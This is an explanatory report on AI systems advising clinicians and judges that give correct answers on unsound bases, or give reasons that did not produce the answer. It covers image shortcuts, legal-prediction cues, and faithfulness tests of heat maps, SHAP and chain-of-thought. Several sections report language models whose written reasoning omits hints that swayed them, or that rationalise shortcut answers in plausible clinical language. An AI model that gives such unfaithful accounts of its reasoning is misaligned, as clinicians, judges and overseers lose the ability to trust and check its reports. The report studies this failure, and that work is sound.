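# Right answers for the wrong reasons in AI advice to clinicians and judges

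## What does it mean for advice to be right for the wrong reason?

Some AI systems advise clinicians on diagnosis and treatment, and others advise judges on bail, sentencing or the law that governs a case. Many also give a reason for their advice, such as a highlighted region of an X-ray, a list of risk factors or a paragraph of legal argument. Advice can be correct while something about the reason is wrong. The system may have relied on a detail with no medical or legal bearing on the case, or the reason it gave may have had no part in producing the answer. The same advice can have both faults.

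Suppose a patient too ill to leave the ward has a chest X-ray in bed, with a portable scanner. An AI tool reads the image, outputs "pneumonia" and colours the lower right lung red. The patient does have pneumonia there, but the tool's output depends on a small text mark that the portable scanner prints in the corner of its images. In the records used to train the tool, patients scanned in bed had pneumonia more often than other patients, so the mark was a good predictor of pneumonia. The tool would still output "pneumonia" if the lung were covered in the image, but not if the mark were erased.

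In a hypothetical court case, a prisoner complains that staff read private medical letters without consent. A legal assistant built on a language model concludes that there was a violation and cites Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. The verdict and the article are both right. A clerk then enters the same facts and asks about Article 3, which bans torture and inhuman treatment and does not obviously apply here. The assistant again concludes that there was a violation. Its verdict was based on the general pattern of the facts (a prisoner, a guard, a complaint) and did not depend on the article.

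In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to tell which department of Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had taken a portable X-ray. It sorted all 6,254 test images correctly into inpatient wards and emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images carried distinctive text, including a note that the scanner was portable. The researchers noticed this only when they went through images by hand. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. A network can therefore exploit such marks, though none of this proves that any particular pneumonia call relied on one.

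The prisoner's letters are an illustration from *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), in which Sadhu, Arora and Seth held the facts of legal cases fixed, swapped the legal authority and checked whether the verdict changed. Most checks on AI legal citations test whether the cited authority exists and supports the point. A model can pass such a check even if its verdict does not depend on the authority at all. In the seven models they tested, naming the right authority was a poor guide to whether the verdict depended on it.

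### Recommendation, rationale and basis

A system's **recommendation** is the diagnosis, risk rating, verdict or action it proposes. The **rationale** is the reason it gives, whether in words, as a list of factors or as a marked image. The **basis** is what the recommendation actually depended on inside the system, whether stated or not. In the hospital case, the recommendation is "pneumonia", the rationale is the red patch on the lung, and the basis is the scanner's text mark.

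A cue is any feature of the case from which the system infers its answer. In this report, a basis is sound when its cues bear medically or legally on the question. It is unsound when it consists of shortcuts, which are cues that correlate with the right answer in the training data but have no such bearing. Many real systems probably use both kinds of cue. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* examined heat maps for correct COVID-19 detections and found highlights on the lower lungs and the borders of the heart, where the disease can show, and also on monitor wiring, breathing tubes and written annotations.

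People can also be right for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) describes a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium, and who does well in multiple-choice exams. If the right answer to a question depended on a subtle finding in the heart tracing, the student could miss the finding and still get the mark, but would get the next patient wrong when the pattern changed.

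Two further terms describe the rationale, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing them is dangerous. A rationale is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the system reached its output. It can be either one without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations and used to explain another model's decisions learns to write text that resembles a human explanation, but nothing in its training guarantees that the text matches what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the accompanying reason and takes it for the system's real one. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful reason may be the worst case in this setting, because the reason's faithfulness has legal consequences.

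Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that nobody can judge faithfulness by reading the rationale, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do that would not need the rationale. Testing for faithfulness requires an intervention, such as a counterfactual test, which changes one stated reason in the case and checks whether the recommendation changes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two patients who differ only in age. If a model finds heart disease in one and not in the other, age mattered, and a faithful rationale should mention it. The paper's working definition of a faithful rationale is one that helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related cases. This is looser than a description of the model's inner workings, but researchers can measure it. By this standard, faithfulness is a matter of degree, as Jacovi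 and Goldberg had urged, and the rationales of all 18 models in the study carried some useful information.

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, caution that a changed answer after an intervention does not by itself prove that the original rationale was faithful. They state more firmly that a model's answer can be complete and correct even if its stated reasoning did not cause it, so a score for completeness or correctness cannot replace a test of faithfulness.

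A rationale can also omit an important part of the decision. *Would this change your answer? (2026)* distinguishes this from asserting a wrong cause. In one of its examples, a user asked for an alternate-history timeline and described Woodrow Wilson as a fascist dictator. In 29 of 30 responses, the model instead wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson, and a reader could not have predicted this from its written reasoning.

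### Four ways to be right

Crossing the two distinctions gives four cases. In the table the patient has pneumonia and the tool outputs "pneumonia" every time.

| Basis | Rationale | What happened | What the clinician can notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | Faithful | The output depended on the shadow in the lung, and the heat map marks the shadow | Nothing is wrong |
| Sound | Unfaithful | The output depended on the shadow, and the heat map marks the shoulder | An odd heat map beside a good answer |
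| Unsound | Faithful | The output depended on the scanner's text, and the heat map marks the text | The shortcut |
| Unsound | Unfaithful | The output depended on the scanner's text, and the heat map marks the shadow | Nothing |

Explanation methods are meant to expose faults like the shortcut in the third row, and sometimes they do. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) applied these methods to systems that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. They found that the systems relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and that they failed at new hospitals.

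The second row shows a different problem. The tool worked properly, but the heat map marked the shoulder, which makes the tool look unreliable. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI (2025)* counts this among the harms of bad explanations, since an unfaithful one can lead people to distrust output that would have helped them. If the heat map had instead marked a plausible patch of lung that the tool hadn't used, the clinician would not have noticed the error.

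When a model's rationale looks wrong, the model may have relied on a bad reason or misreported a good one. *PROSLEX (2026)*, a dataset of Indian criminal cases with expert annotations, includes a case in which GPT-4 picked the correct statute, the one on rioting, but highlighted a passage about a fight as its reason. A fight is not enough to establish a riot. The expert had marked a different passage, in which the appellant led a group that assaulted and threatened hospital staff. A lawyer can see that the fight is the wrong reason, but can't tell from the output whether GPT-4 relied on that passage or used the right one and highlighted the wrong one.

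The bottom row of the table is the hospital case from the start of this section, and on the screen it looks identical to the top row. The clinician looks at the lung, sees the shadow and agrees. *In Search of Verifiability (2023)* argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the recommendation, and the heat map does this by directing the eye to real evidence of pneumonia. But the clinician has verified only the recommendation, and the basis for it is still hidden.

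The usual argument for showing heat maps is that they let clinicians spot a model relying on the wrong part of the image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, using two image models and 303,768 decisions per model at the training hospital and two external sites. They measured how strongly each heat map concentrated on the chest and found that this added almost nothing to the model's own confidence score in separating correct findings from wrong ones. For one model, the relation between a chest-focused map and a correct answer reversed from one hospital to another. The study looked for wrong answers, and a correct answer reached on a bad basis should be even harder to catch this way, because there is no error to find.

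Training can make the problem worse. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) built images of clothing with deliberate shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner that appeared with a particular garment. They then trained models with a penalty for heat maps that highlighted areas outside the garment. The share of the heat map on the garment rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer predicted the garment rose by at most 1.6 points on average.

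### False rationales and unfaithful rationales

A third property is whether the rationale's claims about the patient or the law are true. Studies of AI explanations often don't separate this from faithfulness. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) defines the correctness of an explanation as the extent to which its content is clinically and factually correct, and distinguishes it from both faithfulness and plausibility.

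In the hospital case, the rationale is true, because there is disease where the red patch is, but it is unfaithful. A rationale can also be faithful but false. Suppose a tool misidentifies a fold of skin as the edge of a collapsed lung and cites that edge in its rationale. The rationale accurately reports what the tool relied on but is wrong about the patient. A radiologist can discover that mistake by studying the X-ray, but the X-ray can't reveal that a true rationale is unfaithful, because that depends on how the system reached its answer.

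This matters for reading the research on users, because most studies that manipulate explanations vary whether the explanations are true. Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists rate the factual correctness of explanations for chest X-rays, then showed the cases to 85 doctors and medical students. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to name the architectural style of buildings with AI advice that was always correct. One group received explanations that described features of a different style. Those explanations did not fit the advice and were wrong about architecture, but the design did not take into account whether they matched the model's actual basis for its advice.

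Such experiments can show what happens when people read false reasons beside correct advice. Applying the results to reasons that are true but unfaithful, meaning they played no role in producing the advice, requires a further argument. True but unfaithful reasons could be more harmful than false ones, because an expert may spot a falsehood and discount it but can't use the same check on a true statement. They could also be less harmful, because a true statement doesn't give the reader a false belief about the patient.

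Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether unfaithful explanations impair people's understanding of a classifier. By "correctness" they mean the explanation's faithfulness to the classifier, not the accuracy of the classifier's labels. They simulated a classifier that labelled line charts, so they knew which stretch of each chart determined its label. The 200 participants saw highlights that overlapped this stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and tried to predict the classifier's labels. Their predictions were worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Unfaithful explanations can therefore impair people's understanding of a system, at least past some threshold. The participants were not clinicians or judges, and the study measured how well they understood a simulated classifier, not how they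 used its advice.

An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with those highlights, even though they would have nothing to do with how the system reaches its answers.

### Three kinds of tool

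The rest of this report deals with three kinds of tool, and the gap between rationale and basis opens differently in each.

Image classifiers with heat maps are common in radiology research. The classifier scores each possible finding and flags those above a threshold. A heat map, also called a saliency map, assigns weights to regions of the image and displays them as colours. It is usually a post-hoc explanation, produced after the recommendation by a separate method or a further step. It marks a location without identifying what the classifier responded to there, so a bright patch over the lung could reflect the disease or a wire lying across it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations (2026)*, a study of breast MRI, notes that a map may overlap a lesion merely because of the structure of the image or the way software prepared it.

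Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, call a heat map faithful only if the model uses the image and the map highlights the regions that change the answer when hidden. They hid small patches of chest X-rays one at a time and recorded the effect on the answer. They tested the maps of medical vision-language models, which take in both images and text, and no model met both conditions. One model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. Two conventional classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed the study's checks on which regions their maps highlighted, so the finding does not apply to all heat maps.

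Judges have met risk scores with listed factors more often than any other kind of tool. A risk assessment instrument scores a defendant's chance of reoffending or missing court, for use in bail, sentencing and parole, and hospitals have comparable scores for patients. If the score is a sum of published points, the list of factors can be the calculation itself. With a more complex model, developers may use feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. Two well-known methods, LIME and SHAP, approximate the complex model by fitting a simple one to its behaviour around the case in question. Baer and colleagues note that different methods can give conflicting results for the same prediction. Tools with a simple design also need testing, and Jacovi and Goldberg insist that "inherently interpretable" is a claim until someone has checked it.

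Language models with written reasoning are the newest of the three. A model writes out steps before or with its answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. The result reads like a consultant's note or a draft judgment. Steps written before the answer can influence it, but they may not. Some systems write the explanation after the answer. The one Kayser and colleagues built for their study first predicts a finding, then generates a sentence to go with it in the style of the radiology reports it was trained on. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested the common assumption that written steps reveal what influenced an answer. Mehta planted hints in questions in more than 9,000 test cases across 11 models. The models almost never mentioned the hints unprompted, but they acknowledged them when asked directly.

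## How can a system reach correct answers on a basis it does not state?

Most systems that advise clinicians and judges learn from past cases. Training adjusts a model's weights until its answers match the recorded ones, but does not check which features of a case produced the match. A model can therefore rely on the wrong features and still score well. The rationale given for an answer usually comes from a separate calculation or from further text the model generates, and either can misidentify the features the model used.

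### Four conditions out of six

An early experiment in AI and law shows how a high score can hide a poor basis. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, trained small neural networks to decide claims for a fictional welfare benefit, which paid pensioners' costs of visiting a spouse in hospital. Real law would have been a worse test, because nobody can grade a network's basis without knowing the correct rule. Under the invented rule, a claimant had to meet six conditions:

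1. The claimant is of pensionable age, 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is within a set distance if the patient is an in-patient, and beyond it if the patient is an out-patient.

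The networks learned from 2,400 decided claims, half of them eligible. Each claim consisted of 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant ones, and the networks never received the rule. On 2,000 new claims, three networks of different depths scored 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75%.

Bench-Capon then built claims that met all the other conditions and varied only the claimant's age and sex. Two of the networks awarded the benefit at almost any age, including childhood. The third, which was the least accurate, responded to age, but its threshold was far too low and differed by 15 years between men and women instead of five. None of the three applied the distance condition.

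Accuracy hid these gaps because a claim that failed one condition usually failed others too. For each condition, Bench-Capon's program generated 200 claims designed to fail it and filled in the other facts at random. A network that applied four conditions and assumed that every claimant met the other two, age and distance, would correctly classify all 1,200 eligible claims and the 800 ineligible claims designed to fail one of its four conditions. The remaining 400 claims were designed to fail on age or distance. If each of these also had an even chance of failing each of the four known conditions at random, the network would wrongly accept only 400 × (1/2)⁴ = 25 of them. Its accuracy across all 2,400 claims would be 98.96%.

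All four conditions that such a network applies are legally valid, and every refusal has a valid ground, so it doesn't use a shortcut. The problem is with its awards, because it correctly pays a woman of 70 but would also have paid her at 20.

Bench-Capon retrained the networks on ineligible claims that each failed exactly one condition, and the basis for their answers improved. Women now qualified at about 45 and men at about 50, which is still too early but has the right gap, and the distance condition took effect at about 40 miles instead of 50. The shallowest network still scored 99.25% on the original kind of test, so the score did not reflect the improvement. Building the better training set also required knowing the rule in advance, which someone with only a file of past decisions would not. Bench-Capon considered whether real claims might resemble the better set, since people with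 no chance of qualifying seldom apply, but found the argument inconclusive.

In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021), Steging, Renooij and Verheij repeated the experiment with modern software and averaged the results over 50 runs. They added test sets in which a single condition decides every claim, so a network can do well only if it has learned that condition. The table gives their results for the shallowest network.

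| Training claims | Ordinary test | Only age and sex matter | Only distance and patient type matter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,400, ineligible ones fail one or more conditions | 98.97% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| 2,400, ineligible ones fail exactly one | 96.13% | 86.40% | 85.77% |
| 50,000, ineligible ones fail one or more conditions | 99.80% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| 50,000, ineligible ones fail exactly one | 99.64% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

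Half the claims in the distance test are eligible, so a network that always awarded the benefit would score 50%. At both training sizes, the network with the better basis did slightly worse on the ordinary test, so a buyer who chose by accuracy on that test would have picked the one with the worse basis. Networks learned the two conditions better from 2,400 selected claims than from 50,000 ordinary ones.

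The networks could learn both conditions. When Steging and colleagues reduced the problem to age and distance and removed the irrelevant facts, accuracy on both dedicated tests rose to about 98% or more. In the full problem, the other four conditions were already enough to get the right answer so often that few errors remained for training to correct.

Other learning methods left different gaps. In *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, Steging, Renooij and colleagues review earlier work on the same benefit, including a program that produced highly accurate rules that left out contributions. Several bases can fit the same set of decisions almost equally well, so accuracy alone doesn't show which one a system uses.

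The 2021 replication also covered real law, the Dutch rules on when a person must pay for damage caused by a wrongful act. One requirement is imputability: the act must result from the person's fault, or from a cause for which law or common opinion holds the person answerable. The researchers reduced the rules to ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 examples, covering about a third of those cases, scored 98% to 99% on an ordinary test. The researchers then gave the deepest network cases in which only imputability was missing. Its average output was 0.875, where 0 means no duty to pay and 1 means a duty, so it had largely ignored the requirement.

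The arithmetic resembles that of the welfare benefit. There is no duty to pay in 912 of the 1,024 possible cases, but only 16 of those 912 fail on imputability alone. On a test split evenly between duty and no duty, a network could ignore imputability and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. Networks trained on all the possible cases did learn the requirement, so the others failed to learn it because of their training sample.

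### Cues in real judgments

These experiments used tidy facts and a known rule. Real judgments are long texts, and nobody can write down the complete rule behind them, so researchers have to look for suspicious cues and compare what a model relies on with what an expert considers relevant. T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues (2022) did both in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*. Their models used the court's statement of facts to predict whether it had found a violation.

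One strong cue was the word "represented", which appeared in 68% of the training cases labelled "no violation" and 17% of those labelled "violation". This difference came from the way the court lays out its documents. Of the 3,549 "no violation" cases, 2,608 were applications that the court had declared inadmissible without examining their merits. In almost all of these, the facts open with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. In admissible cases, that information is in a separate section, which the dataset leaves out.

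The same layout gave the inadmissible cases lower paragraph numbers. When the researchers deleted paragraph numbers from the test cases, the original model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell by nearly 30 points to 51. Inserting "represented" into the facts of a case with a violation flipped trained models' predictions. The length of the text and the country being sued also predicted the outcome, though a judge should not decide a case on either. Because court staff finalise the statement of facts only after the decision, its wording may reflect the outcome.

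The researchers found such cues by training very simple models, listing the words those models relied on, and having an expert on the court mark the legally irrelevant ones. They then retrained the main model against a second network trained to recover the cues from the main model's internal representation of the case. Training penalised the main model whenever the second network succeeded.

To measure agreement with experts, the researchers had an expert mark the paragraphs that matter and used an attribution method to score how much each paragraph contributed to the model's prediction. If the expert marked eight paragraphs, the researchers counted how many of them were among the model's eight highest-scoring paragraphs. On the test cases for the yes-or-no violation task, the original model's paragraphs matched 29.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for paragraphs picked at random, even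 though the model predicted outcomes with an F1 score of 81.2. After the full treatment, agreement rose to 34.5%, with an F1 score of 81.5. Agreement was higher on three related tasks but stayed below 50% on all of them.

These percentages are rough. They come from a few dozen annotated cases, and no one had established how closely two experts would agree. They also depend on the attribution method correctly identifying the model's basis. The tests with the inserted word and the deleted paragraph numbers provide stronger evidence, because researchers changed the input and observed the result.

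Valvoda and Cotterell (2024), in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, compared models with judges using past cases rather than highlighted passages. They estimated how much each past case had influenced a prediction by calculating how the prediction would shift if training gave that case slightly more weight. They then compared the influential cases with the precedents available to the judge. For precedents that judges had cited, the correlation never exceeded 0.013. The highest correlation, 0.18, came from a much looser definition of precedent, which counted earlier violations of the same articles whether or not the judge had cited them. Here too, better prediction did not bring a closer match to legal reasoning, since the most accurate model had an overall correlation of 0.085, against 0.137 for the least accurate. All of these were small language models of an older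 generation, so the figures don't carry over to current ones.

### How heat maps, LIME and SHAP explain a recommendation

A post-hoc explanation is an attempt to recover the basis for a finished model's answer. Suppose an X-ray classifier gives pneumonia a score of 0.9. The simplest kind of heat map is made by calculating, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, then colouring the pixels with the largest effect. Those pixels may not be the ones that produced the score. If a scanner's text mark has already pushed the score close to its maximum, a small change in the mark may barely affect the score, and the map can leave the mark uncoloured.

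Integrated gradients, the method behind the agreement scores in the human rights study, is meant to fix this. It starts from a blank input, moves to the real one in small steps, and adds up the effect of each pixel or word along the way. The credit for pixel *i* is

(*xᵢ* − *bᵢ*) × the average effect of pixel *i* on the score between *b* and *x*

where *x* is the real image and *b* the blank one. The result depends on the choice of blank. If the blank is a black image, any pixel that is fully black in the X-ray gets no credit, because *xᵢ* − *bᵢ* is zero. Yet a collapsed lung shows up as a dark area. Other heat maps calculate importance on a coarse grid inside the network and stretch the grid to the size of the image, which can smear a small mark into its surroundings.

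To explain one decision by a model that works from a list of facts, such as a risk score, LIME makes many altered copies of the case and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum of the facts to the model's answers, counting copies more if they resemble the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. A weighted sum can't express a rule in which the effect of one fact depends on another. The weights also depend on how the copies were made, and some copies may describe people who could not exist.

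SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It starts from the model's average output and adds the facts of the case one at a time, recording how much each one changes the output. Because a fact's effect can depend on when it is added, SHAP averages the effect over all possible orders, or approximates that average when there are too many. These averaged effects add up to the difference between the model's average output and its output for this case.

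The distance condition of the welfare benefit shows what this can miss. In the table below, 1 means an award and 0 a refusal. The third column shows the correct rule, and the fourth shows a faulty model that gives half a point for an in-patient and half a point for a nearby hospital.

| Patient | Hospital | Correct rule | Faulty model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-patient | Near | 1 | 1 |
| In-patient | Far | 0 | 0.5 |
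| Out-patient | Near | 0 | 0.5 |
| Out-patient | Far | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the four situations are equally common and the claimant is visiting an in-patient nearby. Both models output 1 for this claim and 0.5 on average, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.5 between the two facts. Under the correct rule, the first fact revealed changes nothing and the second adds 0.5, so each fact gets 0.25 when averaged over the two orders. Under the faulty model, each fact adds 0.25 in either order. SHAP therefore gives the same explanation for both models on this claim, even though the faulty one would refuse every eligible claimant visiting an out-patient far away.

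In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij found a similar problem when they applied LIME and SHAP to their welfare-benefit networks. For the network trained on 2,400 ordinary claims, SHAP revealed the poor basis. Sex and patient type were missing from the 20 most influential facts, and distance ranked no higher than the irrelevant ones. For the network trained on 50,000 ordinary claims, SHAP gave high importance to patient type and distance, and the overall picture looked sound, but the network scored only 60% and 64% on the two dedicated tests. It was using the right facts in the wrong way, and a list of important facts could not reveal this, even if the list was accurate.

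Those results date from 2021, and later results have been mixed. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's 2026 chest X-ray tests, heat maps passed checks on some models and failed on others, so an explanation method that works on one model needs testing again on the next.

### Reasons that language models write

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token by processing all the text so far, including the description of the case. If it states the verdict first, the reasons it writes afterwards can't have influenced that verdict.

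If the model writes its reasons first, they become part of the input for the verdict and can influence it. But the case description is still part of the input, so the model can also get from the facts to the verdict directly, through whatever cues it picked up in training. Its internal calculations may already favour "guilty" before it writes any reasoning, and text that leads towards "guilty" then becomes the most likely continuation. This is one way a hint like those in Mehta's tests can affect an answer without appearing in the written steps. When a problem needs more calculation than the model can do internally, it has to do some of the work in the written steps, but a common charge on familiar facts may not need them.

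Training can strengthen a model's tendency to write reasons that fit an answer. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, report an example from Chinese criminal law. They wanted models to work through a case in four steps, from the facts to the statute, the charge and the sentence. Existing datasets record the facts and the outcome but seldom the reasoning, so the researchers gave a larger "teacher" model both the facts and the actual judgment and had it write the reasoning. A smaller "student" model then learned to produce the reasoning and the outcome from the facts alone.

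In early experiments, a teacher model with no constraints on its writing started from the judgment and worked backwards to reasons for it. A writer who knows the outcome can pick the facts that support it and leave out the rest. A student model trained on such text learns to produce an outcome and a matching argument, but training does not reward it for using the argument to reach the outcome. It can learn to predict the outcome from any cue in the facts, and learn to write the argument as a matter of style.

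Kang and colleagues measured the effect by training two versions of the same student model. One learned from unconstrained, answer-first rationales, and the other from rationales in which the teacher had to reason forward through the four steps. Both then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct outcomes, complete reasoning and agreement between the steps. Their scores on predicted sentences were fairly close, at 0.522 and 0.551, where 1 is an exact match.

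The two students differed much more on a counterfactual test. In each of 500 cases, legal collaborators changed one decisive fact, such as the severity of an injury, the quantity of drugs or the amount of money involved. The student trained on forward reasoning changed its statute, charge or sentence in the legally expected direction in 83% of cases, compared with 60% for the student trained on answer-first rationales. The second student did no better than a model trained on forward reasoning without reinforcement learning, which scored 61%.

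The researchers interpret the higher figure as evidence that the written reasoning drives the prediction. The test does not fully support this, because it changed the facts of the case rather than the reasoning, so a model that went straight from the new injury grade to a new sentence would also pass. The test does show that the forward-trained student's outcomes depended more often on facts that ought to decide them. The forward-reasoning teacher could also see the judgment while it wrote, and the researchers acknowledge that its rationales may still be post-hoc.

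## Do the reasons that medical and legal language models give drive their correct answers?

As far as tests can show, the reasons these models give often don't drive their correct answers. In four audits from 2026, researchers changed or removed something that a model's answer should have depended on, then asked for the answer again. The answer usually stayed the same, which suggests that many of the stated reasons were unnecessary to it. But an unchanged answer can also mean that the model had more good evidence than it needed, so the headline figures need careful reading. The stronger evidence comes from cases where a change altered the answer but the model's written reasons didn't mention that change.

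### Grading the reasons

Researchers first studied the reasons behind correct answers by having doctors grade them. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, on 207 quiz questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It answered 81.6% correctly, compared with 77.8% for doctors working without reference material. It also had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and reason step by step, and a doctor in the relevant specialty marked each part. At least one part contained an error in 35.5% of the correct answers, with mistakes in describing the image the most common, appearing in 27.2%. In one case, GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis but failed to recognise that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, came from the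 same disease.

Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, compared 12 models' rationales on 500 hard questions with rationales that experts had written. Expert graders gave the models average scores between 0.453 and 0.759 out of 1. When a language model graded the same rationales without seeing the experts' reasoning, the averages rose to between 0.823 and 0.907, and its grades correlated only weakly with the expert graders' (0.27 at most). A grader without a reference answer can therefore give a high score to a rationale that misses much of the medical reasoning.

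Rationales for the same correct answer can also differ in quality. *MedGuideX* (2026) reports a blind comparison of rationales from GPT-5.0 and a much smaller medical model on 30 cases that both had diagnosed correctly. Two doctors mostly preferred the smaller model's rationales, especially for completeness and "evidence faithfulness", which here means how well a rationale sticks to the facts of the case.

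None of these grades can establish that a rationale is faithful, because reading it doesn't reveal what the model based its answer on. GPT-4V, for example, could have recognised syphilis from the picture and then described the picture badly.

### Removing one cited finding at a time

A counterfactual test gets closer to the basis, and Bolla and colleagues built a simple one for medical exam questions. A model answers a question and lists the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then remove one of those concepts from the question and ask again, repeating this for each concept in turn. The Causal Faithfulness Score (CFS) is the share of removals that change the answer:

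CFS = |{*c* ∈ *C* : *A*(*q* without *c*) ≠ *A*(*q*)}| / |*C*|

Here *C* is the set of concepts the model cites for question *q*, and *A* is its answer. A score of 1 means every cited concept was necessary, and 0 means none was.

Their worked example is a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and an abnormal great vessel at the heart. Her mother had been exposed to lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. The question asks what further evaluation would most likely find. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone, a feature of the genetic disorder DiGeorge syndrome, and cited five concepts:

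| Cited concept | Answer after removal | Necessary? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Congenital dysmorphic features (the jaw and palate) | Unchanged | No |
| Cardiac anomalies | Changed | Yes |
| Maternal substance use | Unchanged | No |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Yes |
| Hypoparathyroidism | Changed | Yes |

The score is 3/5, or 0.60. The example also shows a weakness in the method, because DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism are conclusions the model drew, not findings in the baby, and the paper doesn't show what the researchers deleted from the question to remove them.

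The full study covered six models and 150 questions. By this test, only 23.3% of the cited concepts were necessary. Incorrect answers had a higher average score than correct ones (0.398 versus 0.212), and this was true in every model. The last column of the table comes from a separate test, in which GPT-4o-mini reworded each question three times and was told to keep all the clinical details.

| Model | Accuracy | CFS, correct answers | CFS, incorrect answers | Answer unchanged by rewording |
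| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 0.23 | 0.35 | 84% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 82% | 0.30 | 0.52 | 86% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 0.09 | 0.41 | 86% |
| MedGemma-27B | 87% | 0.21 | 0.36 | 90% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 55% | 0.25 | 0.32 | 49% |

Bolla and colleagues call this a "correctness paradox". They suggest that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts and then rationalise those answers in plausible clinical language.

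### What an unchanged answer can mean

A model may have used a finding even if removing it doesn't change the diagnosis, because another finding may be enough on its own. Suppose a model diagnoses a disease whenever a patient has at least three of five signs, and its rationale lists every sign the patient has. If the patient has four signs, removing any one leaves three, so the diagnosis stays the same even though the model counted all four.

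| Patient | Signs present | Signs left after removing one | Diagnosis | CFS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Textbook case | 5 | 4 | Unchanged | 0 |
| Borderline case | 3 | 2 | Changed | 1 |

The model applies the same medically sound rule to both patients and reports it accurately, yet its score goes from the lowest possible to the highest. A doctor who followed the rule would get the same two scores.

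Easy exam questions tend to resemble textbook cases, with several findings that point to the same disease. Models mostly get these right, so correct answers should have low scores even if nothing is wrong with the reasons. MiniMax-M2.5 scored 0.035 on the 102 questions that most models answered correctly and 0.382 on the 23 hardest. Redundant evidence would produce this pattern, and so would the reliance on shortcuts that Bolla and colleagues infer for easy questions. They acknowledge that a removal can leave redundant cues in place, and they propose removing several concepts at once. That would be a much better test, because if an answer stayed the same after everything the rationale cited was removed, something outside the rationale must have been enough to produce it.

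Multiple-choice answers also hide partial influence. If removing a finding cut a model's probability for option A from 95% to 60%, the CFS would record no effect because the model would still pick A.

Other problems push the score up. Some models change their answers when a question is reworded without changing its substance. OpenBioLLM-8B gave a different answer after 51% of the rewordings, but after only 28% of the removals of a concept it had cited. The two figures were 30% and 28% for GLM-4.7-Flash, and 14% and 13% for MiniMax-M2.5. Rewording alters more of the text than a removal does, so the comparison is rough. Even so, some concepts were probably counted as "necessary" only because the model's answer was unstable and happened to change when they were removed.

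Wrong answers may well be less stable than right ones, which would raise their CFS for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. The researchers also asked each question ten times and found that the more consistently a model answered, the lower its CFS (a rank correlation of −0.466). They warn that a consistent answer may reflect a consistent shortcut. But it may also reflect plentiful evidence, and an inconsistent answer would often change after an edit no matter what the edit removed. So the lower CFS of right answers (0.212, against 0.398 for wrong ones) doesn't show that they rest on worse reasons.

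The researchers also found that pairs of models agreed on the answer 81.2% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. Much of this apparent disagreement about reasons may come from different names for the same concept, because repeated runs of the same model had just as little overlap, between 3% and 14%, even though their written reasoning was similar in meaning.

### Redactions and hints in three commercial models

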